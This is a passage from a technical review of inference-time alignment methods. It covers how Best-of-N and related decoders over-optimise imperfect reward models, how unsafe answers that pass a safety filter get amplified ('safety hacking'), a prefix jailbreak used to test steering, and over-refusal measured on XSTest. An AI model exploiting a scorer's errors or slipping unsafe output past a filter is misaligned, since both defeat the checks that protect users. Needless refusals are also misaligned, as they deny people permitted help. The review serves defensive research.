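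Whether more optimisation hurts depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, such as those on a normal curve, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Take an answer that scores 10 points above average. If quality and error both follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the answer most likely has about 5 points of each. But suppose quality stays normal while errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of an error above x. The chance of an error above 10 is then 1 in 1,000, while the chance of quality more than 5 points above average is about 1 in 3.5 million. Nearly every answer that scores this high will therefore have roughly average quality and a huge error.

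Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, demanding ever higher scores eventually gives answers no better than the base model's. The answers keep improving if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and quality are even negatively correlated among the top scores when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has.

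A KL penalty may not help, because it can stay small when a very rare event becomes more likely but remains rare. Suppose the base model writes a worthless text with a score of one million once in 10^18 answers, which fits the 1/x³ rule. A steered model that writes it once in 100,000 answers raises its average score by 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 answers are no better. If errors followed a normal distribution, a score of one million would be so improbable that writing the text once in 100,000 answers would mean a divergence of about 5 million.

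This proves that a steered model can get around the penalty, but not that a real optimiser will make it do so. To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, would score too highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. So the worst case looks unlikely for these two models. But light-tailed errors guarantee good results only if they are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured can also occur without a heavy tail.

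### When to stop searching

Khalaf and colleagues study the same rise and fall during decoding. They prove that average true quality has at most one turning point as Best-of-N uses more candidates, so a developer who finds a peak needn't look for a second one. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although they call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it doesn't show that a decline must happen.

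HedgeTune estimates the point at which more selection stops improving true quality. It uses a sample of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. Besides Best-of-N, it can tune Soft Best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and a very high λ gives ordinary Best-of-N. At the right λ, the proxy score and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected answers.

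One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the proxy made misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved 10% more true reward than Best-of-N. Other tests used small reward models trained on labels from a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning avoided the fall in cases where quality rose and then fell, but when the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was no selection.

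HedgeTune needs true scores only once, but they have to come from people or from a more expensive judge, which may have errors of its own. It also sets one search strength for all prompts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may be unable to find the peak for each prompt.

Huang and colleagues explain the peak with a bound on how much worse Best-of-N does than an ideal model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

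C/N + √N × ε.

Here ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. C measures coverage, which is how likely the base model is to write what the ideal model would. If the ideal model writes only good answers and the base model writes them 20% of the time, C is 5. The first term falls as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because Best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, including those the scorer overrates. In the example with 1% bad answers, drawing 16 candidates could raise the share of bad answers to at most 16%, and it actually raises it to 15%.

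Even with the best N, this bound improves slowly as the scorer improves. Cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound by a factor of 100, while the best possible method would cut it by a factor of 1,000. Best-of-N's only setting is N, so a developer can't consider more candidates without also optimising harder against the scorer.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it guards against | What it assumes | Main cost |
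|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer candidates | Errors that only a long search finds | A known stopping point | Good answers that never come up |
| Softer selection | Very high scores that always win | A well-chosen weight on the score | Often returning a lower-scoring answer |
| Penalty for disagreement or unfamiliarity | Unusual text that one scorer overrates | Errors that leave a visible trace | More scoring, and fewer unusual good answers |
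| Pessimistic selection | Rare answers with very high scores | A base model that often writes good answers | A second setting to tune |
| Sampling from the tilt | Selection that hardens as computing grows | A well-chosen weight on the score | Many rewrites, one after another |
| Bounded rewards | Extreme scores | A sensible bound | Lost distinctions between top answers |

Using fewer candidates is the remedy that takes the least compute, and the right number depends on the scorer. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 candidates when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the level of disagreement among real annotators.

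Comparing several scorers can also expose one scorer's mistakes. If three reward models give a good answer 8, 8 and 7 but give an overrated one 10, 4 and 3, a decoder that subtracts a penalty for disagreement will choose the good answer. This fails when the scorers make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it.

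*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gets a similar signal from one reward model. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on the base model's typical answers. The network's predictions are worse on unusual text, so the decoder subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. This takes about as much compute as scoring each answer a second time. The table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first at the best N and then at N = 512. The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

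| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the decoder did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model at all. The reward model evidently scored answers poorly there, so these results are stronger evidence that the penalty helps avoid a bad scorer than that it improves a good one. Because the penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than error, it would also miss the reward model's mistakes on ordinary-looking text, and it could count against a good answer that is unusually short.

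Another way to favour typical answers is to compare the candidates with one another. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds a bonus for answers that resemble the other candidates. The paper's first method, adding a KL term to Best-of-N, brought no improvement in most cases. The bonus needs no extra model, but 256 candidates require over 32,000 pairwise comparisons.

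Huang and colleagues' own remedy, pessimistic selection, changes how fast an answer's probability grows with its score. It aims for

new probability = base probability × max(0, score − cutoff) / β,

where the cutoff makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, as it does in the tilt. In the example with the odd style, setting β to 0.5 gives a cutoff of 5.71. Ordinary answers drop out, and the decoder returns a good answer 91% of the time and a bad one 9% of the time, for an average quality of 7.49. A bad answer gets about twice the boost of a good one. In a tilt with a weight of 2, it would get 55 times the boost.

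The decoder samples from this distribution by estimating the cutoff from a batch of answers, then accepting each candidate with a probability that depends on its score. More candidates make the sampling more accurate without making the selection stricter, so quality never drops below a guaranteed level. The guarantee matches the best possible rate at the ideal β, but that value depends on the coverage and the scorer's error, which developers usually don't know.

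The measured gains are modest. With 8,192 candidates and the weakest of four reward models, Best-of-N lowered the GSM8K accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, Best-of-N raised it by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The researchers tuned β but kept N at 8,192, which put Best-of-N at a disadvantage.

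*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) also questions the theory. It measures success by how often an answer beats one from the base model, and the scorer's error by how often the scorer ranks two typical answers wrongly. By these standards, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the earlier pessimistic method can do much worse. In both papers, Best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. The newer paper proposes a variant that penalises raising an answer's probability beyond a set multiple of its base value, and proves that the variant's performance doesn't decay with N. A developer who can measure quality and tune N still has little reason to use a more complicated method.

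Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, keep the exponential tilt but sample from it instead of looking for the highest score. Their method, QAlign, starts with one answer from the base model and repeatedly revises it. Each time, it picks a random position, has the base model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp((new score − old score) / β) × old length / new length).

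If β is 1 and the lengths are equal, a version that scores one point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. The length ratio corrects for the number of positions where a rewrite could start. After enough steps, the versions behave like samples from the tilted distribution. QAlign then returns the most common final answer or, for open-ended questions, the version most similar to the others. QAlign only needs the model to continue a text, so it can work with models whose token probabilities are private.

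Faria and Smith also estimate that Best-of-N in effect puts more weight on the score as the number of candidates grows. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a weight of 1.6 for 16 candidates and 2.7 for 256. QAlign keeps its weight fixed, so extra computation brings its output closer to the same target. On five tests of maths, knowledge and instruction-following, QAlign made fewer errors than Best-of-N, majority voting and a version of the model retrained on preferences. However, its rewrites can't run in parallel, because each depends on the previous one.

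Sampling from a fixed tilted distribution protects a developer who uses too much compute, but not one who trusts the scorer too much, because the distribution itself can be a bad target. In the example with the odd style, exact samples from the tilted distribution have an average quality of 6.21 at a weight of 1 and 3.61 at a weight of 2. The best weight gives 6.42, below the 7.15 from Best-of-11.

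Reward shaping changes the scores before the decoder uses them. In the example, capping scores at 8 makes good and bad answers tie, and Best-of-256 with random tie-breaking then averages 7.71, while a cap at 9 would have no effect. Smoother shaping, such as an S-shaped curve, doesn't change which answer Best-of-N picks as long as it keeps the scores in the same order. This kind of shaping affects only methods that use the size of the score differences, such as the tilt.

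In *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which bounded reward serves the user best for those methods. They start from a different problem, in which the base model's usual outputs conflict with what the user wants. Suppose the model writes a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. A tilt with a weight of 1 raises the neutral share only to 23%. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

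If rewards must lie between 0 and a bound B, the best reward is B for every answer above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value of the answers that result, and the decoder can estimate it from samples. In experiments, the researchers smoothed the jump at the threshold. On average, GPT-4 rated the shaped decoder's answers at least as good as each baseline's over 66% of the time.

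The proof assumes that the original scores are what the user wants, and only the bound protects against errors in them. In the example with the odd style, using a weight of 1 and B = 3, the rule sets the threshold at 7.6, good and bad answers get the same reward, and average quality is 7.29. With B = 6, the threshold rises to 9.1, only the bad answers get a reward, and average quality falls to 2.71.

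## How can a safety filter and a reward ranking fail together?

The remedies in the previous section address errors in a single scorer, but many systems combine a safety classifier, which filters answers, with a reward model, which ranks them. The system samples N complete answers from the base model, discards those the classifier rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. If the classifier rejects all N, the system returns no answer. Wachi and colleagues call this method constrained Best-of-N.

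An early example is LaMDA, a chat model from Google. *LaMDA* (2022) explains that the model rated its own candidate replies, and the system dropped any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

The ranking score doesn't include safety, so high quality can't make up for a failed safety check, as it could in a weighted sum that included safety. But if the classifier wrongly passes an unsafe reply, the ranking doesn't penalize that reply for being unsafe.

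### Contamination and amplification

In their August 2026 paper, Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as selecting an unsafe answer that passes the safety classifier. They distinguish two causes. Contamination means that some of the answers that pass the classifier are unsafe. Amplification means that the reward model tends to rank those unsafe answers above the safe ones, so they make up a larger share of the returned answers than of the answers that passed.

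In the simplest case, 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe but pass the classifier and score higher than every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever a batch of N answers contains at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

| Candidates | Unsafe answer returned if 1% slip through | Unsafe answer returned if 0.1% slip through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
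| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

With a classifier that lets through a tenth as many unsafe answers, the system can therefore sample only about ten times as many candidates at the same risk. If the system picked at random from the candidates that passed the filter, the risk would stay at about 1% however many candidates it sampled.

The two scorers can be accurate on average and still fail together in this way. In the paper's version of the example, both score every safe answer exactly right. Their average errors approach zero as unsafe answers become rarer, but failure is still almost certain when N is large enough.

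### When more candidates make failure certain

Real reward models seldom rank every unsafe answer above every safe one. The general condition depends on how many answers of each kind get very high scores. For any score t, let

S(t) = chance that a sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t

U(t) = chance that a sampled answer is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t.

On average, a batch of N candidates contains N × S(t) such safe answers and N × U(t) such unsafe ones. Suppose we can choose t for each N so that, as N grows, the first number shrinks to zero and the second grows without limit. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking then approaches 1, because the batch will almost always contain an unsafe answer above t and almost never a safe one.

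For a given N, the probability is at least

(1 − S)^N − (1 − S − U)^N,

which is the chance that at least one unsafe answer scores above t and no safe answer does. If S is 1 in 10,000 and U is 1 in 1,000, a system with 1,000 candidates returns an unsafe answer at least 57% of the time.

This happens even when the reward model's errors are normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed, if they vary more for unsafe answers that pass the filter than for safe ones that do. In one simulation, the base model's answers were safe and passed the filter 39% of the time, were unsafe and passed 1% of the time, and otherwise failed the filter. The safe answers had a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with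 8,192.

When both standard deviations were 0.2, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 candidates. Sampling more answers can therefore make the same system safer or more dangerous, depending on which answers the reward model overrates among those that pass the filter.

The theorem applies to one prompt at a time. If 5% of prompts meet the condition, the theorem guarantees only that the overall rate of safety hacking will eventually reach about 5%.

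### Testing it with real scorers

Wachi and colleagues then tested constrained Best-of-N on 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 was the filter, and an answer passed if its estimated probability of being safe was at least 0.95. The researchers used the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful behaviour, to decide which answers were in fact unsafe.

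They used Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, to rank the answers that passed the filter, then repeated the ranking with Skywork, a newer general-purpose reward model. The answers, the filter and the safety labels stayed the same. The table shows how often the system returned an unsafe answer when at least one answer passed the filter. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

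| Reason for returning an unsafe answer | One candidate | 256 candidates, Beaver | 256 candidates, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer survived | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With one candidate, there is nothing to rank, so the 9.1% comes entirely from contamination. With 256 candidates, a safe answer almost always survives the filter, and a reward model that always preferred safe answers would have reduced the total to 1.6%. Skywork achieved part of this reduction, but Beaver preferred unsafe answers so often that the system did worse than with a single candidate. In the reward distributions, unsafe survivors were more likely than safe ones to get very high rewards from Beaver and less likely to get them from Skywork.

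The paper doesn't explain why the two reward models differ. One likely reason is that Safe RLHF trains its reward model on helpfulness and leaves harm to a separate cost model, which this system didn't use. Beaver may well give a high score to a detailed answer to a harmful request. Skywork was trained on more general preferences, which probably count against harmful answers. Separating safety from helpfulness makes the trade-off easier to adjust, but if this explanation is right, a pure helpfulness score is a risky way to choose among answers that have passed an imperfect filter.

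Amplification added only about four percentage points here, less than half of the initial contamination. The result was also less clear with another filter. With a small ShieldGemma model in place of Llama Guard, set to pass about the same share of answers, safety hacking with Beaver rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 points, so chance may explain some of the increase. The causes still changed in the same way as before. Cases in which no safe answer survived the filter fell to 1.0%, and cases in which an unsafe answer won rose from zero to 13.8%.

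All of these figures depend on HarmBench's classifier, which makes mistakes too. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared several classifiers with the labels of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the experts 78.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless examples. Many of these errors involved harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the classifier may do better on openly harmful requests. Still, Llama Guard was probably right to pass some of the answers that count as safety hacking. The main finding has some support from a different judge, GPT-5 mini, which rated the answers for usefulness and safety together. With Beaver, its ratings fell as the number of candidates grew, even though the reward kept rising.

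### Limiting how much the ranking can favour an answer

Wachi and colleagues' remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, applies the pessimistic selection from the previous section to the survivors. It clips the rewards to a fixed range, then draws a survivor at random, with probabilities that increase linearly with the clipped reward at a rate set by β. If the clipped rewards span a range R, no survivor can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was before this weighting. With R = 4 and β = 1, that limit is five times. If 1% of survivors are unsafe, at most 5% of the returned answers will be, however many candidates the system samples.

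In the simulation, this kept the unsafe share at 1.5% with 8,192 candidates. A smaller β lets the decoder follow the reward more closely, and with β = 0.02 the share rose to 15%.

The remedy can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has already let through, because it has no information about which ones they are. It limits the damage from a bad ranking but makes results worse when the ranking is good. In the experiment with real scorers, it kept safety hacking closer to the level of random selection when Beaver ranked the answers. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained Best-of-N, because Skywork tended to rank the safe answers higher and the remedy weakened that tendency.

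A developer can check which case applies by labelling the highest-reward answers that pass the safety filter. If unsafe answers are more common among these than among all the answers that pass, sampling more candidates will probably make the system less safe. Labelling a random sample of the answers that pass would measure how many are unsafe, but not whether the reward model ranks the unsafe ones higher. The developer would have to repeat the check after changing the filter or the reward model, because changing the reward model alone reversed the result here.

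### Training a model to suit its filter

Developers can also retrain the base model so that its answers are easier for the filter to judge. Ball and Haupt argue that the obvious method, penalising the model whenever the filter blocks an answer, can backfire. Suppose the filter blocks answers with a harm probability of 0.5 or more. A model can avoid the penalty by changing an answer just enough to lower its probability from 0.6 to 0.45, and it gains nothing by lowering it further. Its answers may then collect just below the cutoff, where the classifier is least certain and makes the most mistakes in both directions.

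Boundary Guidance, a training method that Ball and Haupt first published in October 2025, instead adds a helpfulness score to the reward described earlier, the distance between the harm probability and the cutoff. They justify this with a short theorem about the combined system of model and filter. They assume that as an answer's harm score rises, showing it never becomes more valuable and blocking it never becomes less valuable. If the cutoff is at the score where showing and blocking are equally good, the system's value is lowest there.

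However, the theorem doesn't show that moving away from the cutoff is equally good in both directions. Suppose that showing a safe answer is worth 1, showing an unsafe one is worth −1, and blocking is worth 0. With accurate probabilities, an answer with a harm probability of 0.1 is worth 0.8 on average. One at 0.5 is worth 0, and so is one at 0.9, because the filter blocks it. Boundary Guidance gives the answers at 0.1 and 0.9 the same bonus, so only the helpfulness score can steer the model toward the one the user gets to read.

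Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. With the filter in place, GPT-4.1 rated each model's output from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The table also includes models trained on the helpfulness score alone.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness score only | Helpfulness before | Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness score only |
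|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.76 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.79 |

Boundary Guidance made all four systems less harmful, with at most a small loss of helpfulness. But training on the helpfulness score alone worked about as well for the three Qwen models, so the boundary term clearly helped only Gemma. The helpfulness score came from a version of Skywork, which tended to favour safe answers in Wachi and colleagues' experiment. That may be why training on this score reduced harm without the safety classifier.

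The study doesn't include a model trained simply to pass the filter, so it doesn't test the claim that such training pushes answers towards the cutoff. Most answers were also already far from the cutoff before training, which left limited room for improvement. Each result comes from a single training run.

The choice of judge also affects the results. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the boundary term alone, its helpfulness score didn't fall with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but fell by 0.24 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its harmfulness score fell with both judges. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) changed only the language model that judged the answers, and the measured success rate of one jailbreak method ranged from 6% to 88%. They didn't test specially trained classifiers such as HarmBench's.

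One of Ball and Haupt's variations shows the danger of relying on the filter to catch clearly unsafe text. When a classifier labeled a prompt unsafe, they rewarded the model for answers with a higher harm probability, which should have been easier to block. The filter blocked 305 answers from the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 33 before. But it also had more unsafe text to catch, and it missed enough that average harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Harmfulness also rose in two of the other three models.

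Boundary Guidance also rewards an unsafe answer if the classifier confidently labels it safe, a risk that Ball and Haupt acknowledge. These are the only unsafe answers that pass a strict filter like the one in Wachi and colleagues' experiment. Moving answers away from a cutoff of 0.5 might therefore do little to prevent safety hacking, though nobody seems to have tested Boundary Guidance with such a filter.

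### Searching before the answer is finished

Wachi and colleagues assume in their theorems that the system samples N complete answers independently. A decoder that chooses among tokens or blocks doesn't fit this assumption, because each choice changes the text that can follow. The researchers suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores could amplify the filter's errors more than sampling whole answers does, but they haven't shown this.

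The closest evidence is from searches that build solutions step by step. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a search that keeps the highest-scoring partial solution at each step. If the scorer sufficiently overrates a partial solution that can no longer lead to the right answer, the search will keep it and can't recover afterwards. The risk accumulates with each step. If the chance of such a mistake is 2% per step, the search has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without one. Keeping several partial solutions reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the search still fails if all of them are dead ends.

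Choosing at every step can still improve results if the scorer is good. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested three models on 5,975 reasoning questions, with up to 16 candidates per step. A scorer trained to judge reasoning steps raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When the score was each model's confidence in its own text, accuracy didn't change for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two.

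These losses suggest that the models' confidence systematically favoured some wrong steps, perhaps because they were fluently written. Dalal and colleagues instead attribute the losses to random noise in the scores, an example of the winner's curse. But if the noise is equally large for every candidate, a correct step is still more likely to win than any particular wrong one. Similarly, in the simulation of safety hacking with equal errors, adding candidates made the system safer.

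Neither study used a safety filter, and their results may not carry over to one. A wrong step in a proof can make the rest useless, but a later sentence can turn an alarming opening into a safe answer.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) filters unfinished answers for safety but does not rank them by reward. A guard model checks each claim, roughly a sentence, as the base model completes it. If the guard flags a claim, the decoder goes back and the base model writes another. Kang and colleagues prove that the results have the same distribution as the base model's complete answers that pass the guard. This amounts to picking at random from the answers that pass, so contamination remains but there is no amplification. The proof assumes that an answer containing a flagged claim could never pass as a whole, which would be false if a later warning made a flagged opening safe. The proof also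 doesn't cover the altered sampling that the decoder uses when it gets stuck.

The method can also certify an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output. But it defines risk as the guard's estimate of harm, so the certificate doesn't cover unsafe text that the guard misclassifies as safe.

No published study seems to have measured safety hacking in a decoder that both filters and ranks unfinished answers. InferenceGuard comes close, but the same cost model steered it and graded its answers, so the results can't reveal unsafe answers that the cost model wrongly scored as safe.

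## Does steering during decoding beat prompting or retraining?

A developer can also prompt the model for short, safe answers. An instruction such as "be brief and safe" needs no scorer, no access to token probabilities and almost no extra computation. Retraining takes more work at the start, but the finished model answers at normal speed. Most decoding studies compare a new decoder only with older decoders, so they don't show whether steering works better than prompting or retraining.

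### What a fair test needs

A fair test would run the same base model alone, with a plain instruction, with steering, and with the instruction and steering together. Any retrained model in the test should have learned from the same scorer used for steering. Steering often involves generating many candidate outputs, so the other methods should get similar computation.

An evaluation should use a different scorer from the one that steered decoding, because a decoder can raise its score by exploiting that scorer's errors. It should also count refusals separately. In the Swiss-Knife test, for example, the method with the highest safety score refused two-thirds of the prompts. Finally, it should compare answers of similar length, or the result may depend on whether the judge gives longer answers higher scores.

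The usual way to adjust for length is the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval 2, a test with 805 prompts. A language model compares two answers to each prompt, and the raw win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins. *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that the adjusted version fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices and then sets the length difference to zero. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) gives the formula as

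P(win) = σ(α × tanh(length difference) + β × difficulty + γ),

where σ is the logistic function, the length difference is in standardised units, and γ captures what length and difficulty don't explain. Suppose α is 1 and the other two terms are zero. The system then wins 68% of comparisons in which its answer is one unit longer, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Adjusting for length is least reliable when one system's answers are always much shorter, which is the intended effect of a conciseness scorer. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's answers were about 43% shorter than those of a large Qwen model, and the ranking of the two after adjustment depended on the judge and the adjustment method. *reWordBench* (2025) uses a simpler method, comparing only answers whose lengths differ by at most three tokens. That left 100 to 250 pairs per setting, which may not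 be typical of the rest. Neither approach shows whether a short answer left out something the reader needed.

### Counting needless refusals

XSTest measures over-refusal with pairs of prompts that share alarming words. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. A good model answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones.

Plain safety instructions can do badly on XSTest. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a safety reminder raised average refusals on that test from 12.2% to 20.6%, though it kept them below 1% on ordinary science, maths and coding questions. These results come from diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, so the size of the effect may differ for other models.

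A safety classifier can't count needless refusals, because they are safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore searches answers for typical refusal phrases, although this works poorly on models that don't use stock wording. A test in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and separates full refusals from partial ones. Partial refusals matter for decoding because a decoder may start to help and then steer away halfway through the answer. A companion test covers longer conversations.

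### Do automated judges agree with people?

Language model judges can agree closely with people on whether an answer is harmful. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five language models matched that of three people on 92.2% of 500 answers. In *SARSteer* (2025), a single judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 answers. It wrongly flagged 43 safe answers and missed 3 unsafe ones. Both studies tested models that process audio. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognise violent content better than unsafe financial advice.

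Agreement was much lower in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, on answers to jailbreak attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, the test contained only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered 5,205 of the 6,642 harmless. These were hard cases, so the judges are probably more accurate on ordinary answers. But a steered decoder also produces an unusual selection of answers, so a judge's average accuracy may not apply to them.

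Judging conciseness seems harder. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students and three recent language models rate legal analyses by GPT-5.4. The models' conciseness ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.23 to 0.28), partly because the students gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation to predict. But the students and the models agreed on which of three prompts produced the most concise analyses. Judges like these may therefore be good enough to compare two methods over many answers, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

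A few human labels can help correct a judge's ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues use them to fit a regression that predicts human ratings from the judge's score and features such as length, then apply it to the judge's other ratings.

### DeAL against prompts and retraining

*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct comparison in which people rated the answers. At each step, its decoder takes the base model's most likely next tokens and continues the text from each for up to 32 tokens. It then scores each result and adds the weighted score to the log-probability.

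In one experiment, summaries of news articles had to be at most ten words long. This limit was pass/fail rather than a conciseness score, and a summary counted as faithful if it was consistent with the article.

| Model | Method | Within ten words | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Instruction | 16% | 79% |
| Falcon 7B | DeAL | 44% | 48% |
| Falcon 7B | Both | 73% | 72% |
| MPT 7B | Instruction | 3% | 86% |
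| MPT 7B | DeAL | 53% | 79% |
| MPT 7B | Both | 53% | 86% |

Without the length instruction, the base model tended to write long summaries, and the five candidates at each step rarely led to a good short one. The instruction improved the candidates, and DeAL then enforced the limit. Current models probably follow length instructions much better than these did, so steering during decoding would add less.

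The safety experiment used MPT and three reward models: one trained on helpfulness, one on harmlessness, and one on both. HarmfulQ contains only malicious requests.

| Method | HarmfulQ: harmless | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| DeAL, harmlessness only | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, equal weights | 77% | 57% | 48% |
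| DeAL, helpfulness only | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint reward model | 100% | 67% | 67% |

With the safety prompt, 37% of answers on HarmfulQ and 57% on the HH-RLHF harmlessness set were still harmful. DeAL with the joint reward model did better than the safety prompt on all three measures. None of the weighted mixtures of the two separate models beat the joint model on any measure. This is evidence against using narrow scorers here, although the researchers tried only a few weightings. Most of the percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each test set may have had only about 30 prompts, in which case the difference between 60% and 67% helpful would be two answers.

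DeAL had a clearer advantage under attack. When the researchers added "To do that," as the start of the answer, a safety prompt raised the share of harmless answers only from 17% to 20%. DeAL with the harmlessness model raised it to 73%. An instruction is more text for the base model to continue, so a few words from an attacker can outweigh it, while a scorer still affects every later choice. But with the same scorer, only 23% of answers were helpful on the ordinary test.

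Retraining did better than steering on helpfulness. A test on Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model, used the joint reward model both for retraining, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and for steering, with DeAL. With retraining, 80% of answers were harmless and 70% were helpful, compared with 83% and 53% with DeAL. Using both gave 93% and 70%.

### Larger models and newer comparisons

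*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested TPO, a method that revises whole answers instead of steering tokens, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them. The Llama model then explains why the best answer beat the worst and uses this critique to write five new ones. After two rounds of revision, TPO returns the highest-scoring of the 15 answers.

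The researchers also retrained the same starting model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The comparison is unusually fair because the reward model that guided TPO chose these pairs. The table includes a longer TPO search and Meta's own retrained version of Llama.

| 70-billion-parameter Llama | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | XSTest accuracy |
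|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.8% | 27.8% | 87.8% |
| Retrained with DPO | 23.1% | 32.3% | 89.8% |
| TPO, two rounds | 40.5% | 33.0% | 90.4% |
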